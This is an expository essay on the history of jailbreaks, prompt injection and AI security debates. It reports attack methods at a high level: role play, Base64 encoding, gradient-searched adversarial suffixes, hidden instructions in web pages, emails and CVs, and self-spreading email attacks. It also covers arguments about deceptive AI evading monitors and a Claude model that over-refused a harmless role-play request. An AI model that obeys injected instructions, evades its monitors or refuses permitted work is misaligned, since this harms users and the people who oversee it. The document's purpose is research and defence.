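To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods on 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming. They later tried the three best methods on 317 new requests. They read the responses themselves and counted an attack as successful if the model gave an answer on the forbidden topic.

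| | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 requests with no attack | 3% | 0% |
| 32 requests, best method for that model | 94% | 84% |
| 32 requests, at least one of 28 methods works | 100% | 100% |
| 317 new requests, at least one of three methods works | 96% | 99% |

The answers did not have to be accurate, so these figures measure how often refusals failed, not how much the answers would have helped a criminal.

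The researchers also altered their attacks to see which parts mattered. Asking for a cheerful opening worked on 7 of the 32 requests to GPT-4, while asking for a plain "Hello!" worked on 2. That difference is small, but another comparison gave a similar result. Telling the model not to use the usual wording of a refusal worked on 8 requests, while reversing those rules worked on none.

Anthropic appeared to have trained Claude v1.3 against harmful role play, and every role-play attack on it failed. It even refused a harmless request phrased as role play. But other attacks still worked, and an attacker needs only one. An attacker with 28 methods, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of success, has about a 95 per cent chance that at least one will work.

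More capable models could also have new weaknesses. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, usually could not decode requests in Base64, and the main Base64 attack succeeded on only 3 per cent of them. GPT-4 could decode them, and the same attack succeeded on 34 per cent. Wei and colleagues argued that safety measures must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a filter that cannot decode a message cannot detect that it is dangerous. They did not expect larger models or more data alone to solve the problem.

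OpenAI and Anthropic had not published the details of their models' training, so the researchers could confirm their explanation only indirectly. According to *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025), the explanation was still a prominent hypothesis two years later, and researchers did not fully understand why safeguards failed against some jailbreaks.

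### Attacks found by automatic search

People invented the first jailbreaks by hand. Nicholas Carlini, who had helped break defences for image classifiers in 2018 and 2020, wanted to know how language models would fare against an automated search for jailbreaks. In June 2023, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues asked in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* whether models trained to be helpful and harmless would remain so on the worst inputs anyone could construct.

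The first tests used existing programs that search for harmful text inputs. Each program could change up to 30 tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model reads, and it succeeded if the model produced a chosen toxic word. When the changes came after the user's question, the better program succeeded 61 per cent of the time against LLaMA, which had no safety training, but only 8 per cent of the time against Vicuna, a version of LLaMA with safety training.

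The search programs' low success rate against Vicuna did not show that safety training had made the model safe. Carlini and colleagues tested the programs on cases they had set up so that a harmful input was known to exist, and the programs still failed to find it.

Models that accept images were much easier to attack than text-only models because a program can adjust a pixel's brightness in tiny steps, following the gradient towards a harmful answer. Words can't be adjusted this way, but Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search method would give attackers the same control through text.

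Within about a month, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) described such a search in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Carlini was also on this team. Their program looked for a string of text that, when added to a harmful request, made the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing. It used the model's gradient to pick out promising changes to the string, tested a sample of them, kept the best, and repeated the process.

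The strings were 20 tokens long, so a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ of them. The program tested 512 candidates in each of 500 rounds, or 256,000 in all. Random guessing on that scale would have had almost no chance of finding a rare string, as Yudkowsky's security expert had argued in the 2017 dialogue. The search succeeded because it used information from inside the model to decide what to try next.

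A single string could work on many requests. Zou and colleagues developed one using 25 harmful requests to Vicuna, and it worked on 98 of 100 new ones. A string developed the same way for Llama 2, a model from Meta, worked on 84 of the new requests.

The researchers developed the strings on freely available models, but the strings also worked on companies' private models, which the researchers could not see inside. The table gives results for 388 harmful requests.

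| Model | Request alone | At least one string works |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 2.1% |

The test differed between models. Google's PaLM 2 produced eight answers to each request, and the attack counted as a success if any of them was harmful. The strings may have worked well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna was trained partly on ChatGPT's answers.

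Claude 2 complied with only about 8 of the 388 requests, so models could differ greatly in how well they resisted this attack. But the figure covers only one kind of attack. In an example Zou and colleagues published, Claude 2 gave a harmful answer after somebody combined a string with a word game. One of the researchers also spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that GPT-3.5 had resisted, and nearly all of the reworded requests worked.

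The team doubted that developers could repair such flaws after training. Hardly anyone used the best defences for image classifiers, because they were slow, reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures, and usually stopped only a narrow range of attacks.

### Instructions hidden in what a model reads

By early 2023 companies were connecting language models to search engines, email and other software. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out that an attacker no longer had to communicate with the model directly and could leave instructions where the model would find them while working for somebody else. They called this indirect prompt injection.

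Microsoft's Bing Chat could read the web page a user had open. Greshake and colleagues found that text on the page could direct the chatbot, even when the text was invisible to the user. An attacker might also place instructions in search results, in an email, or in code that programmers reuse. The chatbot could then ask the user for personal information, recommend a fraudulent website, or give a false summary of a document. Users might believe the chatbot because they trusted the search engine.

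An email assistant that can read and send messages might also spread an attack. Hidden instructions in a message could make it forward that message to other people, whose assistants would then do the same. If every assistant forwarded it to ten new people, the sixth round would reach a million.

Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Bing Chat, code-completion tools, and their own GPT-4 applications. They showed that such attacks were possible but not how often they would succeed. They also observed that an attacker might be able to state a goal and leave the model to work out the details. A more capable assistant could therefore also be more useful to an attacker.

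The 2023 paper "Not What You've Signed Up For" compared letting a language model read untrusted text to running a program written by a stranger. Security engineers try hard to avoid running such programs, but an assistant that searches the web routinely reads text written by strangers.

### Why the boundary is missing

David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security. In December 2025, he warned security professionals in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison behind the attack's name could mislead people who had learned to prevent SQL injection into expecting an equally complete solution for prompt injection.

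In his example, a recruiter tells a language model to judge whether a CV meets the requirements for a job. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the application. The recruiter thinks of the CV as data, but the model may follow the hidden text as an instruction.

A database handles commands and stored names differently, so programmers can keep the two separate. But a language model processes all its text the same way, reading the recruiter's request and the CV as one series of tokens and calculating which token is likely to come next.

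Chat programs insert markers where a user's message begins and ends, and the user usually cannot change them. But the markers are just more tokens that the model has learned to take into account, and nothing in the model blocks an instruction that appears in the wrong place. People also sometimes want a model to follow instructions in a document, such as the notes on a form they ask it to fill in, so a rule against ever doing so would make it less useful.

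Developers can train a model to give priority to their own instructions, label the data more clearly, or try to detect attacks. These methods reduce the risk but do not create the missing boundary between instructions and data. If a model obeys an instruction hidden in an email only once in 1,000 times, an attacker who sends 1,000 emails has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and a better chance if she learns from her failures.

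In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 recent defences of this kind against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They adapted their attacks to each defence, as researchers had learned to do with image classifiers. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates close to zero for most of the 12.

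In October 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser in which an AI can act on the user's behalf. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, complained that OpenAI had said little about prompt injection at the launch. He then discussed a detailed reply in which Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, described prompt injection as an unsolved security problem.

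David C thought prompt injection might never have a complete solution, and advised designers to assume that an attacker would sometimes succeed. He compared a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with special permissions that can be tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. He therefore advised designers to limit what the model can do with ordinary software. He liked a simple rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that reads someone's text keeps only the permissions that person has. While it reads a stranger's email, for example, it cannot open the company's accounts.

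Such a rule protects the accounts even if the attack succeeds, because safety no longer depends on the model detecting it. Yudkowsky's security expert had recommended the same kind of change for a password file. The rule also limits what the assistant can do. David C accepted that language models might be unsuitable for some tasks if the remaining risk was too great. He noted that SQL injection peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them, and feared a similar wave of attacks on products built with language models.

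### What jailbreaks imply about control

In his December 2022 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander used the first jailbreaks as evidence about the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI had worked hard to make a chatbot that journalists could not trick into saying it loved racism, but users defeated those efforts. Alexander wrote that whatever readers thought of offensive chatbots, they should worry that a leading company could not make its AI do what the company wanted.

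He also replied to people who expected an intelligent AI to behave well because it would understand what its programmers meant. When a user asked ChatGPT to speak as Yudkowsky, it could explain why its own answers were wrong and then give them anyway. This supports the distinction Yudkowsky later drew between understanding human values and acting on them. It is weaker evidence about ChatGPT's goals, since a system trained to continue text may produce both the explanation and the bad answer because the user asked for them.

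Alexander compared OpenAI's task with Redwood Research's attempt to keep injuries out of stories. By his account, Redwood had needed 6,000 examples to halve its failure rate. If every further 6,000 halved it again, about 120,000 examples would cut the rate to a millionth of its original level. He suspected the rate would never reach zero. The comparison is loose, because Redwood trained a separate filter, whereas OpenAI trained the chatbot itself.

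He conceded that OpenAI would probably solve its immediate publicity problem, and that its chatbots might eventually become about as secure as ordinary computers, which most people use as intended while a few experts can break them. He thought the same approach might work for the next few products, but would fail once a single mistake could be disastrous, or once an AI was intelligent enough to behave well only while being watched. He hoped the first serious failures would be small.

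Readers of Astral Codex Ten raised several objections. One argued that OpenAI did have a means of control, because it could remove unwanted material before training, and a model could not reveal what it had never learned. In this reader's view, the company had chosen to train on a vast amount of unchecked text because that was easier. Filtering might work for a specific set of instructions, but it would be harder for knowledge that a model could piece together from ordinary textbooks.

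Another reader noted that developers did not want their AIs to have wants at the time, though this reader expected that to change within ten years. Other writers have argued that a jailbreak shows a user controlling a model against its developer's wishes, and that the model's obedience to the user is not evidence that it has harmful goals of its own.

The experiments of 2023 strongly support Alexander's narrower claim, which is only that OpenAI tried to prevent certain answers and users got them anyway. He also claimed that companies had no better method ready for much more intelligent systems. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* gives more direct evidence for that claim, quoting a 2023 statement in which OpenAI's Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever said they had no solution for controlling a superintelligent AI.

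Jailbreaks alone are not enough to support Alexander's larger conclusion that an AI might turn on people without an attacker. People searched for each jailbreak, so its success is evidence about the worst case. When Wei and colleagues gave GPT-4 their 32 harmful requests without any attack, it answered only one. Alexander's conclusion also requires a reason to think that an AI's ordinary work will lead it into situations its training did not cover, or that the AI will itself look for ways around its restrictions. Mismatched generalization gives some support to the first possibility, because it shows that a model's good behaviour can fail to extend as far as its abilities. It does not show that the model will pursue a harmful goal in a new situation, and in the jailbreaks of this period models usually obeyed the user.

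The reply that users were in control also assumes that the training which failed to produce reliable refusals would still give a model reliable goals. If developers use the same methods for both, failure at one is some reason to doubt the other. The reply also fits jailbreaks better than prompt injection. If a user asks for a summary of a web page and her assistant then forwards her emails to the page's author, she was not in control of the assistant.

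Attacks can also cause harm whether or not the AI has goals. Carlini and colleagues noted that if advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, a single successful attack might be devastating. One of Alexander's readers had similarly pointed out that a helpful AI could give a would-be killer the skill to make a biological weapon.

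## The dispute over whether security intuitions fit trained networks, 2022 to 2025

By 2022 developers were building their most capable AI systems by training neural networks, but Yudkowsky had worked out most of his arguments about the security mindset using hypothetical designs. Several people who took the danger of advanced AI seriously disagreed about whether experience in computer security taught them anything about training.

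### One chance to get it right

On 5 June 2022 Yudkowsky posted *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 points about why he expected AGI to kill everyone. He thought builders had to succeed the first time they ran an AI capable of this, because nobody would be left to try again if they failed. According to MIRI's later version of the list, he would settle for a powerful AI with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

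Yudkowsky believed people could solve AI alignment within a hundred years if they could retry as often as they liked. As an example of what people learn by retrying, he pointed to neural networks. For decades, most used a complicated function called the sigmoid, until researchers found that a much simpler one, which replaces negative numbers with zero, worked better. Training sends corrections backwards through a network's layers, and each sigmoid shrinks a correction to a quarter of its size or less, so after ten layers at most about a millionth of it remains if nothing else changes it. The simpler function passes on the whole correction whenever its input is positive. Yudkowsky feared that people would build the first dangerous AI with alignment methods as poor as the sigmoid.

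Some of Yudkowsky's points resemble problems in computer security. One is about developers who use a detector to find an AI's harmful thoughts and then train them away. Suppose the detector flags 100 thoughts, and training removes 80 but changes the other 20 into forms the detector misses. The detector now flags none, although 20 remain. Yudkowsky also repeated his view from the AI-box experiments that the people operating an AI are not secure.

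When explaining why nobody else had written such a list, Yudkowsky said that he had noticed these dangers without anyone persuading him, that he did not know how to teach others to do the same, and that the ability probably had something to do with the "security mindset". This is a claim about researchers, and it has the circularity that Amodei had complained of in 2013, since the main evidence for Yudkowsky's ability was his own conclusions about AI. MIRI left the point out of the later version, where Yudkowsky complained instead that AGI developers look for flaws less diligently than engineers who check an ordinary bridge.

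### Learning from failures and checking answers

Christiano replied two weeks later in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He questioned several assumptions that Yudkowsky shared with security engineers, though he did not mention security. He accepted another shared assumption, about optimization pressure, agreeing that developers probably had no reward signal they would want an arbitrarily intelligent AI to pursue as hard as possible.

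Christiano agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. His first objection was that Yudkowsky often confused this with the claim that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before then, which Christiano denied. He was more worried that companies could sell useful AI without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to learn how to solve it in time.

The two men were closer on this than Christiano suggested. In MIRI's version of the list, Yudkowsky accepted that developers can learn from weaker systems and can deliberately provoke some problems early. He doubted that they would foresee every important problem, or that solutions found this way would still work on a much stronger AI. Christiano thought researchers could, for example, study how an AI might pretend to be aligned. If they solved that problem, they could then study others that the pretence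 would have hidden.

Security engineers assume that if a flaw exists, an attacker may find it. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was right to credit future AIs with a similar ability to find ways to cause trouble, but wrong not to give similar credit to the people looking for solutions. Suppose there are 20 lines of research, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of success. A critic who calls every one hopeless will be right about 18 of them on average, yet there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will work. But if all 20 depend on the same doubtful assumption, that chance may be little better than 10 per cent. Also, unlike a burglar who has opened a safe, researchers may not be able to tell when they have succeeded in aligning an AI.

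Christiano also argued that in almost every field, checking an answer is much easier than producing one. For example, finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can quickly check the answer by multiplying 83 by 97. Yudkowsky thought people could not check any plan powerful enough to stop other developers from building a dangerous AI. Examples from computer security support both views. Testers can check that an attack works by trying it, but checking that a program has no exploitable flaw is very hard. People who read a plan from a possibly dishonest AI face the harder task of ruling out flaws.

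One commenter on *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* had privately written a similar list of disagreements. Another commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, asked why the list had stayed private and said that people who thought they had solutions should talk about them.

### A security tester's lessons

On 21 June a security professional called elspood posted on LessWrong about lessons from more than twenty years of attacking and defending computer systems. The first was that no system becomes secure by accident. elspood used to ask programmers to imagine at least three ways to abuse every new feature. For an online shop, these might include paying −$100 or ordering 2⁶⁴ + 1 items. A computer that stores the quantity in 64 bits cannot hold a number that large, and might record the order as one item. Few programmers took to this way of thinking, but having one or two who did made a great difference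 to a team.

elspood tested one client's website every year and always found the same flaw. An attacker could enter program code where the site expected ordinary text, and a visitor's browser would run it. Each year the client added a filter against the latest attack. A filter that deletes the word "script" turns "scrscriptipt" into "script", so the attacker only has to adjust her text. The proper fix is to convert special characters before the site displays them, so that browsers show the text instead of running it.

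Yudkowsky had predicted the same trouble with patches for AI. But elspood thought lists of known attacks were still worth making, because the software industry had needed many examples before it understood the proper fix. AI researchers would have to imagine most of their examples, since the first real example might kill them.

elspood paid more attention than Yudkowsky to incentives. In elspood's experience, the best predictor of how many security flaws an organization's software had was how strongly its leaders supported security. One company threatened to dismiss any programmer who marked a flaw as closed without fixing it. elspood suggested paying people who reported dangerous AI projects, perhaps eventually as much as a billion dollars. The market could not be relied on to punish carelessness. The retailer TJX suffered one of the largest data breaches in history, and its share price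 soon recovered.

elspood wrote in one heading that assurance requires formal proofs and that these are impossible. elspood cited the halting problem, a mathematical result that no single method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will finish. This does not rule out proofs about particular programs, such as the operating-system kernel that Gerwin Klein's team had verified. In *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible*, a discussion of the post, a commenter thought that proving software secure was much more feasible than much of alignment. elspood agreed that people could prove many, or even all, of the security properties they wanted, but for alignment they would first have to work out what to prove.

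A later reviewer on LessWrong called computer security one of the best places to learn about the challenges of AI alignment, and said few people had written about the connection. elspood's experience is useful evidence about organizations, because organizations will also build advanced AI, but it is weaker evidence about training. elspood argued from decades of insecure software that people should expect an unaligned superintelligence to destroy them, but did not explain how training would produce one.

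### Whether the mindset makes predictions

In March 2023, Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, challenged the use of security intuitions. He had watched Yudkowsky argue on the *Bankless* podcast that AI was nearly certain to end humanity, and thought that optimists too rarely engaged with Yudkowsky's specific arguments. Pope put the chance of catastrophe at about 5 per cent. He studied how people form their values and how developers might guide a similar process in AI.

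Pope thought the case for a security mindset depended on the claim that intuitions from computer security can predict which alignment research will be difficult or valuable. He saw no reason to believe this. He argued that most fields are unlike computer security, and that more people would have learned the mindset if it were useful in many of them.

He also doubted Yudkowsky's sense of what is difficult. Yudkowsky had assumed that generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images that fool another, could not have worked on the first try, but their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, got them working in less than a day. One reader counted this against Yudkowsky, but had heard that other people had tried similar ideas and failed, and thought Goodfellow might just have been unusually good at it.

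A commenter replied that Pope had missed the spirit of the security mindset, which affects what people notice and which questions come easily to them. Someone with this mindset asks how an alignment proposal would fail. In another discussion, a reader objected to treating the mindset as a set of rules about software, since Schneier had introduced it with an example about mail-order ants.

This is a good answer to Pope if the mindset is only a habit of asking questions, as it was for Schneier. But it does not justify Yudkowsky's confidence, because someone who has thought of a possible failure must still judge how likely it is. Christiano had offered to compare predictions with Yudkowsky on any question where Yudkowsky's intuitions ought to give him an advantage. Christiano wrote that if there were no such questions, people should doubt that the past twenty years had given those intuitions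 much support.

Another reader disliked the security mindset because it rewards people for reporting failures that hardly matter, and cited a March 2023 LessWrong post by the user lc about security professionals who report flaws that nobody could exploit. The post's title recommends the custom of demanding a proof of concept, a working demonstration of the attack. Somebody replied that these were parochial matters with no bearing on the dangers of AGI.

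Pope pointed out that security professionals can usually tell whether someone has broken a system, whereas alignment researchers present a result and then disagree about what it means. For example, some people had worried that training might create self-reinforcing patterns that exploit flaws in the training process. One person found that this happened in a case with 16 adjustable numbers. About two and a half years later, another person tried 1,000 numbers and got very different results, but this still did not settle the question for real networks, which have far more.

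### How networks differ from rockets and ciphers

Pope compared machine learning to quantum mechanics, which people misunderstand when they picture particles as bouncing balls. Researchers can often swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little effect on its performance, but a rocket would fail if engineers swapped its parts.

Researchers can also edit networks by adding together the changes from separate training runs. Suppose one of a network's learned numbers is 0.50, and extra training on French changes it to 0.53, while extra training on arithmetic changes it to 0.48. Applying both changes gives 0.51, and a network with all its numbers edited this way is often better at both tasks than the original. Pope thought that anyone who added and removed pieces of a cipher so freely would soon make it insecure. Even adding the salt to a password after hashing instead of before makes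 the salt nearly useless.

A commenter called these comparisons superficial. The commenter noted that programmers can put the salt at either end of a password without harm, and that rockets probably have many modular parts. Researchers also do not edit neural networks at random.

Pope's examples count against elspood's rule that a system will exhibit any failure its designers did not guard against, since nobody designed language models to survive having their layers swapped. But the people who made these changes were not looking for harmful ones. Szegedy and colleagues had shown with image classifiers that a network can withstand a good deal of random noise and still fail after much smaller changes chosen by a search. Whether this matters for alignment depends on whether anything is searching for such flaws.

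### Whether the system is thinking back

Pope thought that training an AI usually involved no adversary looking for flaws in the method. A security measure that blocks 99 per cent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt. But if a training method produces an AI with good values 99 per cent of the time, using it once does not make it less reliable the next time. Pope considered such a method very close to a full solution.

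How safe a 99 per cent reliable alignment method is depends on how often developers use it. If they used it 100 times and the results were independent, there would be about a 63 per cent chance of at least one misaligned AI. Pope suggested training several AIs and having them check each other, which would help unless they shared a flaw. Developers would also need a way to know that the method was 99 per cent reliable, and they could not learn this from tests that misaligned AIs also passed.

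Pope accepted that users attack AI systems, but he noted that ChatGPT was not trying to jailbreak itself. He wrote this three years before AI agents broke into outside computers in 2026. He also denied that an aligned AI must withstand every possible input. Extreme pain or exhaustion could make any good person behave badly, but people try to avoid such situations. Pope thought an AI that did the same would not need to be invulnerable.

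Pope thought GPT-4 already had weak preferences of this kind. His evidence was the chatbot's answers to questions about jailbreaks, which is not very convincing, because OpenAI had trained it to give answers that people approve of. He also remarked that a security mindset would be a terrible way to bring up children, but that comparison supports his argument only if training an AI resembles bringing up a child, which was part of the dispute.

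The commenter who had defended the mindset said that security differs from ordinary software engineering in "whether the system is thinking back". A burglar responds to the owner's precautions, and so might an intelligent AI. The commenter was frustrated that Pope saw malicious users as the only intelligence in the system, when the point of AI was to build an intelligent machine.

Pope replied that the mathematical laws of training are not a thinking adversary. He said that a misaligned AI would be one, and that a security mindset would be appropriate if developers created such an AI. The commenter agreed with both statements. An onlooker added that the laws of training might not be a thinking adversary even if the minds that training produced were.

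The commenter then argued that developers need the security mindset before they start training. Training searches an enormous range of programs for one that scores well on the developers' examples. A harmful program may also score well, so developers must choose the scoring rule and the examples with great care. This argument about optimization pressure, which also appears in MIRI's 2017 dialogue, does not require an enemy.

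Pope thought developers had already made great progress with this problem. He cited research on a language model that learned linguistic rules from a few ambiguous examples. When the model had little earlier training on ordinary text, it tended to learn a shortcut that happened to fit the examples, but with more of that training it tended to learn the intended rule. The study shows, for grammar only, that a search can find the rule its designers meant even when their examples also fit another rule.

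Pope and the commenter now agreed that training is not an enemy and that a misaligned AI would be one. They disagreed about how many of the scoring rules and examples developers might choose would produce such an AI, and neither could count them. The commenter had also asked whether alignment methods that work on a system that isn't thinking about them would still work on one that is. Pope did not answer this in the exchange, and the commenter did not discuss Pope's comparison between the two 99 per cent success rates.

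### Where an adversary would come from

Yudkowsky again cited human evolution as evidence that training can go wrong without an attacker, this time using the example of people's taste for ice cream. Pope replied that evolution could change only the genome, which determines how a person learns, and could not adjust each person's desires directly, the way developers can adjust the numbers in a network. People like ice cream because eating it rewards them, so Pope concluded that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions, though he admitted that this would not be easy.

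A reader asked whether Pope was just telling developers to use the correct reward. He said he wasn't proposing anything, only denying that the ice cream example showed a failure relevant to alignment. Another reader argued that AIs would eventually leave their selected training data and learn from the real world. On this view, developers would then control how an AI got its rewards but not what it got them for, much as evolution does with people.

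A reader successfully challenged one detail of Yudkowsky's argument, his claim that nothing in the ancestral environment contained as much sugar, salt and fat together as ice cream. The reader calculated that an equal mixture of honey and animal fat is 41 per cent sugar and 50 per cent fat, compared with about 20 and 10 per cent for ice cream. Someone, apparently Yudkowsky, conceded the point but thought it made the analogy more meaningful, because it was now even harder to see how anyone could have predicted what people would crave.

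Christiano had suggested animal breeding as a better comparison than natural selection, because developers can deliberately shape an AI's training. He guessed that humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would probably turn out that way, at least until they became far more capable than people are now.

In November 2023 Pope and Nora Belrose, another machine learning researcher, developed the case for optimism in the essay "AI Is Easy to Control". They emphasized that developers can read and change every number in a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain. Training uses this access to adjust all the numbers towards better performance. Belrose and Pope expected training to dismantle any secret plot against the developers, because the parts of the network that maintained the plot could be used to improve performance instead.

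This argument is strongest if plotting makes the AI noticeably worse at its work. Christiano had agreed with Yudkowsky that a sufficiently capable AI might perform well in training regardless of its goals, because good performance would help it keep its influence. Training would then do little to remove the plotting, unless the planning used up resources that the AI needed. Developers can also read every number without knowing what the numbers mean, as Yudkowsky had complained in *AGI Ruin*.

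### Space probes, reactors and computer security

On the podcast, Yudkowsky had also compared alignment to building the first rocket. He said he was surely wrong about something, but that builders of a new rocket don't expect their mistakes to make it go twice as high on half the fuel. Pope thought Yudkowsky resembled a critic who says the rocket will fail, not the engineer who says it will fly, and that the rocket's chances improve if the critic has misunderstood rockets.

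Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, returned to such comparisons in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which uses space probes, nuclear reactors, and computer security to illustrate different difficulties. Engineers cannot retrieve a probe for repairs after launch. A nuclear reaction can grow faster than operators can respond. In computer security, attackers look for unusual inputs that designers overlooked.

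An AI could present only some of these difficulties. For example, developers might be unable to correct a powerful AI once it was running, even if it never looked for flaws in its safeguards. Pope's argument that training has no adversary would weaken the comparison with computer security, but not the comparison with space probes.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) objected to the book's reliance on comparisons in general. They run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, and wrote that their critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. They considered the book the closest thing to a standard statement of the case for AI doom, but complained that it offered "vague theoretical arguments", illustrated with long parables and analogies, instead of evidence.

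Their objection is a good argument against the book's title, which states its conclusion as a certainty. A comparison with computer security can explain why a hidden flaw would be dangerous if an AI were looking for it, but not how likely training is to produce such an AI. Pope and his critics had not settled that question.

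## Security methods inside AI companies

While researchers argued about whether training could produce an adversary, AI companies borrowed methods from computer security to deal with people who might misuse or steal their models. They started with red teaming and bounties.

### Red teams and bounties

Red teaming began in military war games and spread to computer security long before AI developers adopted it, as *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recounts. Bounty programmes, which pay outsiders who report flaws, also came from computer security.

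*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) recommended that AI developers use red teaming and bounties to back up claims that their systems were safe. Red teaming mostly used a company's own resources. People outside the company had little incentive to look for problems and no formal way to report them, so the paper suggested trying bounties for finding bias and safety problems. It also warned that if companies shared their red-teaming methods, they might all test in the same way and feel safe from attacks that the method missed.

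Software companies once treated independent security researchers as enemies. Bounties for reporting flaws gave the researchers an income and the companies time to repair a flaw before anyone published it. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) argued that people who investigated harm from AI were still in the position security researchers had been in before bounties, with limited access to the systems and often hostile developers. In July 2021 Twitter offered bounties for finding biases in the program that cropped its users' pictures. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) cites several later programmes, including one from the US Department of Defense.

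Bias bounties adapt the bug bounty from software security. A software company can usually reproduce a reported bug and tell whether a repair has worked, but the judges of a bias bounty first have to agree on what counts as a flaw.

### The first large studies of language models

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues at DeepMind used one language model to attack another. The attacker wrote 500,000 questions for a chatbot, and a third program, trained to recognize offensive text, flagged more than 18,000 of the replies, or about 3.7 per cent. The researchers then trained the attacker by rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. One version succeeded more than 40 per cent of the time, but its questions were much less varied. The chatbot also repeated private information from its training data and gave out real telephone numbers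 as its own.

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic paid 324 workers, who made 38,961 attempts to get harmful answers from models of three sizes. Larger models were harder to attack if they had been trained with human feedback (RLHF), but not if they had no safety training. The most resistant models wrote 16 answers to each message and showed the worker the two that another program rated least harmful, though they often resisted attacks by giving evasive answers. People who reviewed the conversations often disagreed about whether an attack had worked.

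A red team in computer security may try to get into a building, trick an employee or copy a database. These studies tested only what a model wrote in reply to typed text, and they mostly reported how often attacks succeeded. That rate depends on who is attacking. A model that resists most paid testers may still fail against one persistent expert, as research on adversarial examples had shown for image classifiers.

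By 2023 Anthropic was also using specialists. In *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety*, the company described a trial project on biological risks and said such work took a lot of time and expert knowledge.

### The threat model behind Constitutional Classifiers

In August 2024 Anthropic (2024) offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer many different harmful questions. HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, handled the invitations. Participants would attack a new protection before Anthropic deployed it publicly.

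*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described a protection meant to stop people without scientific expertise from using Anthropic's model Claude to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such people need reliable answers because they cannot tell a correct answer from a mistake. They also need detailed help with nearly every step of a long process, so a trick that works on one question is of little use to them.

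This is why the researchers concentrated on universal jailbreaks. Suppose a project requires 100 answers, and finding a jailbreak takes ten hours. An attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each answer will spend 1,000 hours looking, but one who finds a universal jailbreak will spend ten.

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues complained that research on adversarial examples rarely began with what a real attacker would want. Sharma and colleagues did begin there, and as a result they claim only narrow protection from their filters. That protection does not cover an expert who is missing one fact, or a thief who copies Claude's weights and runs the model without the filters.

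### How the filters learn

Two additional language models act as filters. One reads what the user types, and the other reads Claude's answer as it appears. Anthropic trains both from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what to allow and block. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow explaining school chemistry but not obtaining restricted chemicals.

A model that has not been trained to refuse requests writes questions of both kinds and answers them. Other programs translate and reword these examples and insert some into known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks, much as in the DeepMind study. Anthropic trains the filters on all of this and on many harmless requests, so that they don't block too much. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples.

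The second filter has to act before an answer is complete, because users see the words as Claude produces them. After each token it estimates the chance that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Training tries to make this total small:

λ × A + Σ B(t), summed over every token t in the answer.

B(t) is the error in the filter's estimate after token t. Sharma and colleagues include A, the filter's error in predicting ordinary text, to keep training stable, and λ sets how much A counts. Since every token adds to the total, a filter that detects a dangerous answer at the tenth token scores better than one that detects it at the hundredth.

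### Paid attacks and automated tests

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype. The more of ten forbidden questions they got it to answer, the more they earned. Nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as an unprotected model would give, the best participant got six answers. Some attackers still got harmful information past the filters.

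Sharma and colleagues summarize the effort as over 3,000 hours, a cautious figure. Their central estimate from usage logs was 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

A mistake in the software around the filter caused one apparent universal jailbreak. The filter had detected the harmful answers, but the software let up to 128 more tokens through before stopping each answer. Sharma and colleagues concluded that testers should attack the surrounding software as well as the filter itself.

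The prototype also refused far more requests than would be acceptable in a commercial product. Anthropic therefore built a second version and tested it with automated attacks deliberately excluded from the training data.

| | Prototype | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 405 invited people | Automated jailbreak attempts |
| Subject of the questions | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
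| Result | Nobody got all ten answers | Refused over 95% of attempts, compared with 14% without filters |
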